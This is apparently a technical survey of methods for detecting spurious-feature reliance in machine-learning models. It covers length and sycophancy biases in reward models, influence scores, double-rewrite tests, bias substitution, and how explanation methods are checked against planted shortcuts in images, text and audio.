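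The scores are too imprecise to correct labels automatically. At the threshold that catches 80% of the labels flipped towards length, the method also flags 34% of the unflipped labels. Because flipped labels are rare, only about one in seven flagged pairs has a flipped label. For sycophancy, the figure is about one in sixteen.

Some of the other flagged pairs may have been mislabeled from the start. To check, Min and colleagues trained on the original labels and had four people, two of them co-authors, judge the 100 pairs with the most harmful influence and 100 random ones. The judges did not know the original labels.

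| Pairs | Original label wrong | Original label right | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length, flagged | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| Length, random | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| Sycophancy, flagged | 55 | 36 | 9 |
| Sycophancy, random | 33 | 59 | 8 |

The method clearly finds doubtful labels in real data, especially for length. A "wrong" label is one where the new judges preferred the other answer, so the survey does not establish that length or flattery swayed the original judges.

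The model trained on the length-flipped data did not prefer longer answers overall. It agreed with people on 49.9% of the validation pairs where they preferred the shorter answer and 44.9% of those where they preferred the longer one, which means it chose the longer answer in about 47% of all validation pairs. A model trained on the original labels did so in 42%, so the flipped labels had pushed the model towards longer answers. Influence scores can thus find the labels that push towards a bias even when the model does not show that bias overall. The same figures put both models' overall accuracy slightly below 50%, so they had learned little about which answers people prefer.

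Retraining supports the direction of the influence scores. When Min and colleagues reversed the 9.84% of labels with the most harmful influence, accuracy rose from 49.9% to 64.1% on the pairs where the shorter answer was better, but fell from 44.9% to 38.1% on the others. Overall accuracy rose by only about two points, so the model mostly shifted towards short answers. The same procedure worked better for sycophancy, where overall accuracy rose from about 64% to 70%, though on only 321 pairs.

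### Rewriting an answer twice

A perturbation test measures reliance more directly. Language models can rewrite an answer to change one attribute, but they tend to change other things too. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) proposes rewriting each answer twice so that these unwanted changes cancel out.

Their example tests whether starting with a vowel affects a film review's score, which it should not. They added typos to the reviews that started with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, but also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing these two versions suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. GPT-4o then rewrote the corrected version to start with a vowel again, and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewritten versions, neither of which has typos, gives the correct effect of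 zero.

Write $\mathrm{Re}(y,w)$ for a rewrite of answer $y$ that has the attribute if $w=1$ and lacks it if $w=0$. For an answer that has the attribute, the estimated effect is

$$\delta = r\big(x, \mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - r\big(x, \mathrm{Re}(y,0)\big)$$

When an answer lacks the feature being tested, Reber and colleagues first rewrite it to add the feature, then rewrite it again to remove the feature. They average the results for answers that originally had the feature and those that lacked it, both separately and together, because removing a feature can have a different effect from adding it.

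As they added more typos to the reviews starting with a vowel, both a simple comparison of the original reviews and the single-rewrite method found an increasingly negative effect, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. In a second check, they treated a sentiment classifier as the reward model and measured the effect of length, which should be small. They made length and positive sentiment increasingly correlated in the test data. The estimate from the simple comparison followed the correlation and the single-rewrite estimate drifted slightly, but the double-rewrite estimate again stayed near zero.

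The cancellation assumes that the rewriter's unwanted changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the score adds to that of the attribute. The first assumption fits typos well because GPT-4o corrects them in either direction. It probably fits length less well, because a rewriter may add facts when it lengthens an answer and drop them when it shortens one. Rewriting twice would not cancel these changes, so the estimated effect of length would include the value of the extra facts.

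The double rewrite gave much smaller estimates of the effect of length than the simple comparison did on several leading reward models. Reber and colleagues suggest that the reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of poor measurement. One of the models was designed to correct biases in another, including length bias. By their estimates, it improved less than it seemed to and may have started to penalise complexity.

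### Comparing the scores with human judgments

A reward model should sometimes prefer the longer answer, so sensitivity to length is not an error in itself. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) therefore asked people to judge the same rewritten pairs as the models. The researchers used the double-rewrite method to exaggerate five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They collected three human judgments for each of 100 pairs per feature. They tested four reward models trained on Skywork, a public preference dataset, and three commercial language models acting as judges.

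Skew is how often a model prefers the exaggerated version, and miscalibration is how often its choice differs from that of the human majority. A bias can have high skew but low miscalibration. The models preferred lists in 89.5% of pairs, compared with 60.1% for the wordier version, but people liked the lists too, and the models' choices differed from theirs on only 12.6% of the list pairs. For jargon and vagueness, the models' choices differed from people's more than half the time.

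Matching the average human preference is not enough either. The reward models chose the sycophantic answer about as often as people did, but disagreed with them on 40.6% of pairs. If people and models each chose the sycophantic answer about half the time, and their choices were unrelated, they would disagree on about 50% of pairs. The commercial models were more obviously biased, preferring the sycophantic answer 75–85% of the time, versus about 50% for people. With 100 pairs per feature, differences of less than about ten points could easily be due to chance.

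For mathematics, a tester can hold quality fixed without asking people to judge it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) used GSM8K, a set of school maths questions. For each question they prepared a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (about 170 words on average) and a wordier correct answer (about 480 words). A reward model that ignores length should score the correct answer above the wrong one equally often, whether the correct answer is the shorter or the wordier one.

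All five reward models had a significant gap, but the direction varied. The oldest performed at chance when the correct answer was concise and much better when it was wordy. Several newer models, trained on data selected to remove length bias, did worse when the correct answer was wordy. A test that looked only for a preference for long answers would have missed that these newer models sometimes chose a wrong answer because it was shorter.

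Fein and colleagues also tested hedging by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to otherwise identical answers. Using a fixed phrase avoids errors that a rewriter could introduce. All five models preferred a wrong answer without the hedge to the same answer with it. When the correct answer had the hedge, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

### Differences between kinds of task

Without environment labels, a tester can still compare a model's accuracy across kinds of task. RM-Bench provides right and wrong answers to the same prompts, each in three styles: short, long, and long with formatting. In "easy" comparisons the right answer has the more elaborate style, in "normal" ones the styles match, and in "hard" ones the wrong answer does. *SteerRM* (2026) notes that many reward models are close to random guessing on the hard comparisons, and interprets this as reliance on style. A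 model that judged by style alone would get nearly all of them wrong, so a score near 50% suggests that the model uses both style and substance.

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) reports the results by task for a reward model based on the open language model Gemma 2 9B and trained on Skywork. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five training runs.

| Task | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus hard |
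|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5 | 73.2 | 29.9 | 60.6 |
| Code | 73.0 | 52.2 | 29.1 | 43.9 |
| Maths | 88.7 | 60.6 | 21.4 | 67.3 |
| Requests to refuse | 99.1 | 98.6 | 96.9 | 2.2 |
| Safe requests to answer | 96.3 | 92.2 | 74.9 | 21.4 |

Style changed the model's choices far more in maths and chat than in requests that it should refuse. The small effect on refusals could mean that the model doesn't rely on style there, or that a refusal is such a strong cue that style can't overturn the choice, just as a clearly visible cow can hide a classifier's reliance on grass. Comparing the answers' scores, as well as which answer wins, would help to separate these explanations.

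A correction for style also had very different effects across tasks. Wang and colleagues sampled slight variations of the trained model and measured how the loss on each of 74,508 training pairs varied with the loss on each kind of comparison. If variations that do better on a training pair also do better on the hard comparisons, giving that pair more weight should improve accuracy on those comparisons. This measure is closely related to an influence score but does not require inverting the Hessian. They used the results to reweight the training pairs and retrained the model.

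Overall, accuracy on hard comparisons rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, while accuracy on easy ones fell from 87.6% to 73.6%. The gap between the two vanished in chat, stayed the same in code, and reversed in safe requests, where accuracy was 52.2% on easy comparisons and 89.1% on hard ones. For safe requests, the model had apparently started to favour short refusals over full answers.

They traced much of this reversal to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected answer was a refusal and the preferred answer was more than twice as long. The correction had reduced the average weight of these pairs to 0.27, compared with 0.97 for all pairs. When they reset these weights to 1 and retrained, easy accuracy on safe requests fell by only 13.3 points instead of 44.1. Retraining gives much stronger evidence of the pairs' effect than ranking training examples would. The result also illustrates how a feature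 can be spurious in one task and useful in another, because preferring the longer answer helps a model avoid needless refusals.

Comparisons between datasets give similar results. Ravuru and Srivastava searched the preference benchmark RewardBench 2 for cues and found that they differed between subsets, but did not test any reward model on them. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) reports that standard reward models for mathematical reasoning scored longer answers much lower. But this result comes from comparing existing answers, and harder questions may need longer answers and get lower scores for other reasons.

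Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested a published correction that removes the part of the score predictable from length. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the correction cut the average strength of the correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037 across five reward models. This figure pools answers to different prompts. Among answers to the same prompt, the four newer models had a negative correlation after the correction, and for three of them it was stronger than before. On GSM8K, all five models had a positive correlation after the correction, and for the four newer ones it was stronger than before. The pooled figure did not show this remaining length bias, whose direction depended on the dataset.

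### When one bias replaces another

Suppressing one spurious feature can increase the effect of another. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They demonstrated it by training a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, to maximise a reward model's score minus a penalty for length. They compared training without the penalty to training with it at two strengths, using four random seeds for each of the three settings.

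| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence stated by the model | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, and accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change. But the model became more confident and less accurate on open questions. Training without the penalty had not changed confidence or accuracy, so the penalty caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues attribute it to the reward model's preference for confident answers. This fits the hedging test by Fein and colleagues, which included the same reward model. Some of the lost accuracy could also come from brevity itself, if shorter answers leave less room to work out the facts.

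A simplified case illustrates the mechanism. Suppose that a reward model adds one point for each unit of length and one for each unit of confidence. In the language model's answers before training, both features are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Training usually balances the reward against a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the original model. If $g$ lists the reward's weights on the features and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the features, the best policy shifts their averages by

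$$\text{shift} = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\Sigma g$$

The table shows the shift in confidence when $\beta = 1$, before and after a correction that sets the weight on length to zero.

| Correlation of length and confidence | Shift in confidence before | Shift in confidence after |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| 0 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| +0.5 | +1.5 | +1.0 |

If long answers tend to be less confident, a reward for length limits how much training raises confidence, and removing that reward doubles the increase. Yet the reward model's weight on confidence is 1 in every row, before and after the removal. A perturbation test of the reward model would measure that weight correctly but miss the doubling, because the doubling also depends on the language model being trained.

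Lamparth and colleagues prove a more general version of this result. No score computed from a fixed set of test answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias or overcorrects, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. Testers can distinguish them by comparing the answers of language models trained with the original and the corrected reward, provided they measure true quality and the other spurious features. None of the 30 published works in a survey on correcting such biases reported all the evidence needed.

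Length and flattery are also linked. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that took the person's side were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after controlling for the model and the prompt. A penalty on length could therefore favour flattery, although there was no significant change in sycophancy in the training experiment.

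Testing features one at a time is therefore not enough. If developers correct the reward model for length, its earlier results on the other features no longer predict how the language model will behave. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy after every correction, with at least two different starting language models. Instead of full training, developers can generate several answers to each prompt and keep the one with the highest reward, which takes less compute. Even with these checks, the bias may have moved to a feature that nobody measured.

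## How detection methods are checked against known shortcuts

Detection methods can disagree about the same model and the same input. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) applied four common methods of scoring words by importance to a BERT model that classifies the sentiment of film reviews. For one sentence, one method gave the name "eastwood" the highest score of any word, two gave it the lowest, and the fourth put it in the middle. Nobody could tell which method was right without knowing how much the model relied on the name, and that was unknown.

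Researchers check detectors on models whose reliance on a spurious feature they already know. They plant a spurious feature in the training data, train a model on it, and see whether the detector finds the feature. They also need a model that ignores the feature, because a detector that reports a shortcut in every model would pass the first check.

### Why planting a correlation is not enough

A model may not learn a shortcut even when its training data contains a planted correlation. For example, the network trained on images of aeroplanes and cars stacked above images of clothes did not rely on the aeroplanes and cars.

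How much a network relies on a planted feature can depend on which training pictures contain it. In *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, Mulchandani and Kim (2025) drew a line through the middle of 100 training pictures (2% of one class) in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. To measure reliance, they drew the line on test pictures of another class and counted how many the network assigned to the first. The network misassigned nearly all the test pictures when the 100 training pictures were those whose objects it found hardest to learn, and almost none when they were the easiest. With the easy pictures, the network picked up the line early in training and later stopped using it.

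A detector that found no reliance on the line in the second network would be right, but a benchmark that treated every planted feature as learned would count this as a miss. The researchers therefore have to check separately whether the network relies on the feature, usually by adding or removing it and measuring how the output changes. They can do this because they know what they planted, whereas someone testing an unfamiliar model doesn't know which features to check.

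### Tags, stripes and blurred backgrounds

Adebayo and colleagues ran the most thorough early check of this kind. They used hand X-rays sorted into five age groups, knee X-rays sorted into five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In one class of each dataset, they planted a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for example, every image in the pre-puberty group had the tag.

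To confirm what each model had learned, they defined a spurious score. Take images without the feature that the model does not assign to the feature's class $j$, add the feature to each, and count how many move to that class:

$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(\hat y(x^{+}) = j \;\big|\; \hat y(x) \neq j\big)$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $x^{+}$ is the same image with the feature added, and $\hat y$ is the predicted class. If the model assigns 160 untagged X-rays to age groups other than pre-puberty, and adding the tag changes 144 of those predictions to pre-puberty, the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues called a model spurious if its score exceeded 0.85 for one of the features, and normal if its score was below 0.1 for all three features and every class. These cut-offs make the correct answers clear, but they leave out models that rely moderately on a feature.

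They tested three families of methods that explain a finished model: heatmaps of the important pixels (feature attribution), influence rankings, and concept activation, which measures how a class score responds to a concept that the tester chooses. They compared the output of each method in three ways:

1. **Known shortcut.** The tester looks at images with the feature. For heatmaps, the measure is how closely the spurious model's map matches an ideal map that highlights only the feature.
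2. **Unknown shortcut.** The tester has only images without the feature. The measure is how similar the spurious and normal models' explanations are. If they are alike, nothing would alert the tester.
3. **False alarm.** The tester looks at images with the feature, but the model is normal. The measure is how closely its explanation resembles the spurious model's, or the ideal map.

They compared heatmaps using the structural similarity index, which equals 1 when two images are identical. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and above 0.75 as high.

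### Heatmaps that highlight an unused tag

The heatmaps usually highlighted the tag when the model relied on it, but they also often highlighted it when the model did not. The table shows how similar heatmaps computed in four ways were to the ideal map on images with the tag.

| Heatmap method | Hand: relies | Hand: ignores | Knee: relies | Knee: ignores | Dogs: relies | Dogs: ignores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
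| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

For the dogs, the two kinds of model are almost impossible to tell apart, and the plain gradient matched the ideal map better for the model that ignored the tag. Guided backpropagation matched best when the model relied on the tag, but its maps for the normal models also matched well. Part of the similarity may come from the index itself, because two mostly blank maps will score as similar whatever they highlight. Comparing the columns is therefore more informative than looking at the absolute values.

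When the tester had only untagged images, the maps of the spurious and normal models had a similarity of 0.32 to 0.42 for the first three methods and 0.64 to 0.75 for guided backpropagation. By the paper's scale, the first range means the maps differed a good deal. But a tester usually has only one model and no normal copy to compare it with. Two normal models trained from different random seeds might also produce quite different maps, so a difference alone would not indicate a shortcut.

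Blur was harder to detect than the tag, even for a tester who knew about the blur. Similarity to the ideal map ranged from 0.13 to 0.35 across the three datasets. However, an appendix to the paper gives values of 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same measure on the hand X-rays. The paper's conclusion matches the lower values, but the discrepancy makes the blur result less certain than the tag result.

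### Concepts and training examples

The concept activation method, TCAV, starts with a set of images that show a concept, such as the hospital tag. The tester trains a simple classifier to separate these images from others using the model's internal activity. The classifier gives a direction that represents the concept, and the tester then measures how a small step in that direction changes the model's score for a class.

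TCAV distinguished the spurious models from the normal ones when the tester tried the tag or the stripes as a concept, but it struggled with blur. It produced no false alarms in this comparison. When the tester tried only the parts of the hand that a radiologist would inspect, a statistical test found no difference between the spurious and normal models. That test could easily miss a real difference with so few concepts, but regardless, TCAV gives results only for the concepts that the tester thinks to try.

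Influence ranking gave similar results. For test images with the planted feature, more of the top-ranked training images had that feature when the model was spurious than when it was normal. The normal models had presumably trained on clean images, which would make some of this increase automatic. The share of top-ranked training images from the same class as the test image, a common quality check, was also higher for the spurious models. A tester using that check would have trusted the ranking, and perhaps the model, more.

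The influence formula helps to explain why the test image needs to have the feature. Adebayo and colleagues computed influence on a linear model that they had trained to imitate the network. Each gradient is again the prediction error times the features, so without the Hessian, the influence of training image $j$ on test image $t$ is proportional to

$$(\hat y_t - y_t)^\top(\hat y_j - y_j)\,\sum_q z_{t,q}\,z_{j,q}$$

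where $\hat y - y$ is the list of errors for each class and $z_q$ is the value of feature $q$. Suppose one feature registers the tag and is zero when there is no tag. For an untagged test image, that feature adds nothing to the sum for any training image, however much the model relies on it. The ranking then depends on other features, such as the shape of the bones. Adding the tag to the test image restores the term and moves tagged training images up the list. The Hessian complicates this by mixing features that occur together, but the main effect remains.

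A tester therefore has to choose a tagged image, and has little reason to do so unless they already suspect the tag. Likewise, every test pair in Han and colleagues' study of word overlap had the overlap they suspected.

### The study with 200 participants

Because similarity measures do not show what people would conclude from an explanation, Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told some participants, chosen at random, about possible spurious features, but not the others. The table shows the median ratings.

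| What participants saw | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Spurious model, not told | Spurious model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the people who saw TCAV results and knew about the possible features rejected the spurious model. The researchers conclude that none of the methods works when the tester does not know what to look for.

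The ratings support a slightly weaker conclusion, that the explanations apparently raised some doubt about the spurious model but not enough for people to reject it. Among people who knew nothing about spurious features, those who saw heatmaps or TCAV rated the spurious model one point below the normal one, while those who saw only predictions rated the two equally. Influential training images did not help, because people who saw them gave good and bad models the same rating. Only 51 of the 200 participants were machine-learning researchers or practitioners, so specialists might do better.

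*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) later challenged the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. A tester can also find a shortcut from a test image that doesn't contain it, as in Bacha and George's experiment with the misclassified sheep that lacked a red square. But the tester in that experiment needed a map of the important pixels in the training images as well as the ranking.

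### Invented words in text

Bastings and colleagues designed a similar check for text and used a stricter test to confirm reliance. They planted invented words in film reviews and in online comments labelled as toxic or not. In the simplest version, one word determined the label. In another, that word determined the label only if a second invented word was also present. In the third, the order of two invented words determined the label. In the two-word versions, they also added single invented words to ordinary examples so that neither word predicted the label alone.

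They then trained two models of each type, one on the original data and one on the data with the shortcut, and tested both on texts where the invented words determined the label regardless of the rest of the text. The models trained with the shortcut scored at least 99.7%, and the others scored 50%. This shows that the shortcut was needed to classify these texts correctly and that the models trained with it followed it almost every time. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 points on average, so a standard test would not have revealed the problem.

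The table shows what share of the highest-scoring words belonged to the shortcut, as a range across three datasets. An LSTM is an older type of network that reads a text word by word.

| How the method scores a word | Model | One word | Word in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | BERT | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |
| Length of the gradient | LSTM | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.54 | 0.51–0.56 |
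| Average of the gradient | BERT | 0.39–0.44 | 0.34–0.46 | 0.41–0.44 |
| Gradient times input | BERT | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |
| Gradient times input | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.35–0.76 | 0.81–0.92 |

No method in the table did well on both models. A method could also do well on the simplest shortcut but poorly on a slightly harder one. Gradient times input always found the single word in the LSTM, but when the shortcut needed two words, it found only about a third of them in long film reviews. Pezeshkpour and colleagues' saliency maps found a single planted word only 12–13% of the time. Bastings and colleagues say those maps used the average of the gradient, which does badly on BERT.

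All the results come from one training run per model, so small differences may not be reliable. The scores also measure only how often a method finds a shortcut the model uses. Applying the same methods to the models trained on the original data would show how often the methods highlight the invented words when the model doesn't rely on them. Such false positives were the main weakness of the heatmaps for images.

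### Sounds that occur together

Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, tested a method that does not need the tester to name a feature in advance. They selected real recordings in which two sounds occurred together, such as applause with laughter, rather than inserting an artificial signal. For each of five pairs, they trained one classifier on recordings of the target sound with the second sound and another on recordings of the target sound without the second.

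The detector masks short stretches of each recording to find the parts that matter to the prediction, and keeps the most important 10%. Six audio-language models describe what remains. For each model, a language model condenses its descriptions of 30 recordings into a list of five concepts. A concept counts if it appears in at least three of the six lists.

To confirm reliance on the second sound, Bolaños and colleagues compared each classifier's performance on test recordings with and without it. The table gives the average of the percentage of target-sound recordings the classifier recognised and the percentage of other recordings it rejected.

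| Target and second sound | Trained with it: tested with / without | Trained without it: tested with / without | Concept found after training with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 94.3 / 86.8 | 80.1 / 89.9 | "Laughter" |
| Car, male speech | 89.7 / 76.7 | 81.3 / 80.7 | "Male speech" |
| Liquid, female speech | 84.7 / 57.9 | 82.9 / 82.9 | "Speaking" |
| Bird, wind | 88.9 / 71.3 | 84.5 / 76.2 | "Continuous sound" |
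| Dog, clock | 79.1 / 79.7 | 82.1 / 85.6 | None |

The classifiers learned four of the five correlations, and the detector clearly identified three of those four. It did not report a clock sound for the dog classifier, which had not learned that shortcut, or any of the second sounds for the five classifiers trained without them. These are good results for a method that isn't told which shortcut to look for, though five pairs are too few to estimate an error rate.

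The reliance on wind is less certain than the other three. The two sets of test recordings contain different clips rather than the same clips with one sound removed. A classifier that had never trained on windy bird recordings still scored 8.3 points higher on them, so they may be easier to classify. That could account for nearly half of the 17.6-point drop in the classifier trained with wind. For the other three pairs, comparing the two classifiers does not change the conclusion.

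The detector also reported "explosion" and "crowd noise" for applause, and "sneezing" for dogs. Bolaños and colleagues attribute "explosion" and "sneezing" to mistaken descriptions by the audio-language models. They consider "crowd noise" a possible discovery, because 21 of the 30 applause recordings had crowd-related labels, but they did not test whether the classifier relied on it. The finding of no false alarms therefore covers only the five sounds they controlled, and a tester would still have to remove each reported sound to check whether the classifier relies on it.

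### Models that rely on a shortcut to different degrees

Most of these checks test whether a detector can distinguish strong reliance on a shortcut from none. Researchers vary the strength of the spurious correlation to test whether the detector can also measure levels of reliance in between.

In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested a perturbation method against known shortcuts. The method automatically finds a concept in a picture, hides it, and measures the change in the model's output. They had first compared its results with the effect of blacking out marked regions. For a ResNet-18 trained on faces, the rank correlation with this reference was 0.615 for the method and 0.319 for TCAV. But the method and the reference both hide a region and measure the change, so some of the agreement comes from their similar design. Tokas and colleagues ran a second check to address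 this.

In one check of a detection method, researchers trained 11 classifiers, adding a coloured block to a different share of the training pictures for each, from 0% to 100%. Each class had its own block colour. As the share rose, the classifiers lost more accuracy when the block was missing, which confirms growing reliance on it. The method's average score for real concepts, such as hair or glasses, fell at the same time. Across the 11 classifiers, its correlation with the accuracy gap was 0.85 on faces and 0.82 on scenes, compared with 0.27 and −0.42 for TCAV.

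This is evidence that the method can detect when a model uses real concepts less, but the test did not require the method to find the block. The average could also fall because a model had become less confident for some other reason. A tester with only one model would have no series of classifiers to compare it with, so a low average would be hard to interpret.

OSCAR, the method in Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, is more direct because it compares the suspect model with two others. It tests whether a model relies on a person's sex, a feature that may have no visible marker in a chest X-ray. The steps are:

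1. Train a baseline model for the same task on data balanced by sex, and another model to predict sex.
2. Make heatmaps for all three models, divide them into regions, and rank the regions by importance. Take each region's median rank over the test images.
3. Remove from the suspect model's ranks, and from the sex model's, whatever the baseline's ranks predict. Then correlate what remains.

A high correlation means that the suspect model differs from the baseline by attending more to the regions that reveal sex. The correlations were between 0.76 and 0.97 for models trained on data where sex and the label almost always went together. As Achara and colleagues raised the share of exceptions in the training data from 0.5% to 40%, the correlations fell and accuracy for the worst-served group rose. The correlation approached zero for chest X-rays and became negative for faces.

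The method includes a permutation test, which shuffles the regions 10,000 times and recalculates the correlation each time. This test probably makes the results look more certain than they are, because it treats the regions as independent. A ResNet-50 heatmap for pictures of this size starts as a 7 by 7 grid, and enlarging it gives neighbouring regions nearly the same values. The test also does not measure how much the result would vary if all three models were retrained. Achara and colleagues checked that separately on faces with several random seeds, and the correlations were stable.

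A common way to detect shortcuts is to test whether a simple classifier can read the suspect feature from the model's internal activity. For ResNet-50 models trained on faces, the AUC for reading gender was 0.982 in the most biased model and 0.972 in the balanced one. For chest X-rays, the AUCs for reading sex were 0.924 and 0.909. The balanced models contained almost as much information about gender or sex but treated the groups much more equally. A detector that looks only for this information will therefore produce false alarms.

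### Evidence without a planted shortcut

Some papers validate a detector without using models whose reliance on a spurious feature is known. They can, for example, simulate data from an assumed causal model, as Vlontzos and colleagues did for the Normalised Sensitivity Ratio. Such data satisfy the method's assumptions, so they cannot show how it fails when those assumptions are wrong.

Detection methods can also be checked against labels from domain knowledge, such as a list of the features that cause demand for hired bicycles. Like the simulations, these labels do not show which features the trained model uses. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) makes the converse point that knowing what a model relies on does not establish how the phenomenon it models works.

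The labels can also be wrong. Tokas and colleagues inspected a standard collection of pictures labelled with 170 concepts and excluded 27 concepts, including "clock", "mouth" and "faucet", because their labels were unreliable. Testing a detector against such labels could count its correct answers as errors.

Improvement after repair is better evidence because it concerns the model. In OSCAR, Achara and colleagues used their maps to weaken the regions associated with gender and strengthen those associated with the task, without retraining. For a ResNet-50 that identified blond hair, accuracy on the worst combination of hair colour and gender rose from 20.8% to 74.8%. When they moved the map's values to the wrong places, that accuracy averaged 21.1%, which rules out the possibility that any reweighting of the picture would have helped.

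The same repair did little for chest X-rays. Worst-group accuracy rose from 25.9% to 30.3% in one network and fell from 34.6% to 33.4% in another, even though OSCAR had found strong correlations in both. The detection may still have been correct, because signs of fluid around the lungs appear in different places in different patients, and a fixed map may be poorly suited to the repair.

A repair can also work when nobody has detected the shortcut. Mulchandani and Kim trained a model to tell men from women, using pictures in which some of the men but none of the women wore glasses. They removed a small share of the hardest training pictures in each class, without checking which ones showed glasses, and the model became much more accurate on women with glasses. If a detector had chosen those pictures, the improvement might have looked like proof that the detector had identified glasses as the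 shortcut. A fair test would compare the repair with one that removes equally difficult pictures without the suspect feature.

### From planted shortcuts to natural ones

Planted shortcuts tend to be easier to detect than natural ones. A tag has sharp edges and a fixed position, and Mulchandani and Kim note that earlier studies often used features present in 95–97% of a class. But a model can rely heavily on a feature that most of its training examples lack. In Mulchandani and Kim's own data, only 10% of the men wore glasses at first, yet the model's accuracy on women with glasses fell substantially.

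Some methods for finding the examples responsible fail when the correlation is this weak. One common approach relies on a model learning examples with the shortcut early and having trouble with the exceptions. In CIFAR-10, this worked when the planted line was a strong signal. Nearly all the pictures with the line were in the easier half of the training set, and adding the line to another class caused 58.0% of its test pictures to be misclassified. When the signal was weaker, pictures with and without the line were equally spread from easy to hard, although the line still caused 13.8% of the test pictures to be misclassified. The approach also failed for glasses, even when half of the men wore them.

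This result concerns finding the feature in the training data, which is different from measuring a model's reliance on it. Adding glasses to pictures of women should still reveal the problem, because the test does not depend on how common glasses were in training. The difficulty is knowing to test for glasses. Most of the methods tested by Adebayo and colleagues also failed to identify which feature to test, even though the features were much more common.

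Influence rankings could provide stronger evidence for a weak shortcut than for a strong one, provided that the tester picks the right input. Suppose about 10% of the men in the training pictures wear glasses. If the tester examines an ordinary picture of a man, about one in ten of the most influential pictures might show glasses by chance, so nothing would stand out. If the tester instead examines a picture of a woman with glasses that the model has misclassified, and the ten most influential pictures all show men with glasses, chance is a very unlikely explanation. The same list would mean little if 90% of the men wore glasses.

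A model may learn a shortcut from only a small share of the pictures that show it. Mulchandani and Kim removed the 10% of pictures of men with glasses that were hardest to learn, and the model became much more accurate on women with glasses. Removing as many as 97% of the pictures of men with glasses, starting with the easiest, did not help. A test that averages influence over every picture with glasses would dilute the effect of the few that matter, and a test that removes a random half would usually leave enough of them for the model to learn the shortcut again.

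A detector's success in finding reliance on a bright tag added to images is weak evidence that it would find reliance on glasses or a difference in exposure. A tester can get more relevant evidence by planting a feature in the same data that resembles the suspected one in size, frequency and visibility. The tester then trains the same kind of model, confirms that it learned the shortcut, and runs the detector. If the detector misses the planted feature, its failure to find a natural one means little. To check for false alarms, the tester can also run the detector on a model trained without the planted feature.

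## How the choices made in a test change its result

To use any of these methods, a tester has to choose which inputs to measure, which parts of the model to include and how large a score counts as a finding. Some of these choices can reverse the result. Researchers have measured the effects of only a few of these choices, mostly on small models.

### The inputs on which influence is measured

An influence score depends on which inputs the tester picks to measure the loss. Min and colleagues used influence scores to find preference labels they had flipped towards longer answers. When they measured influence on validation pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer, the AUC for detecting the flipped labels was 0.800. It fell to 0.202 when they instead used the 3,492 validation pairs in which people preferred the longer answer.

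That is far below the 0.5 expected from random guessing, and reversing the ranking would give 0.798. Training on labels flipped to favour the longer answer makes the model score long answers higher, which lowers the loss on pairs where the longer answer won. The flipped labels therefore look helpful on this second set, although the model and its training data haven't changed.

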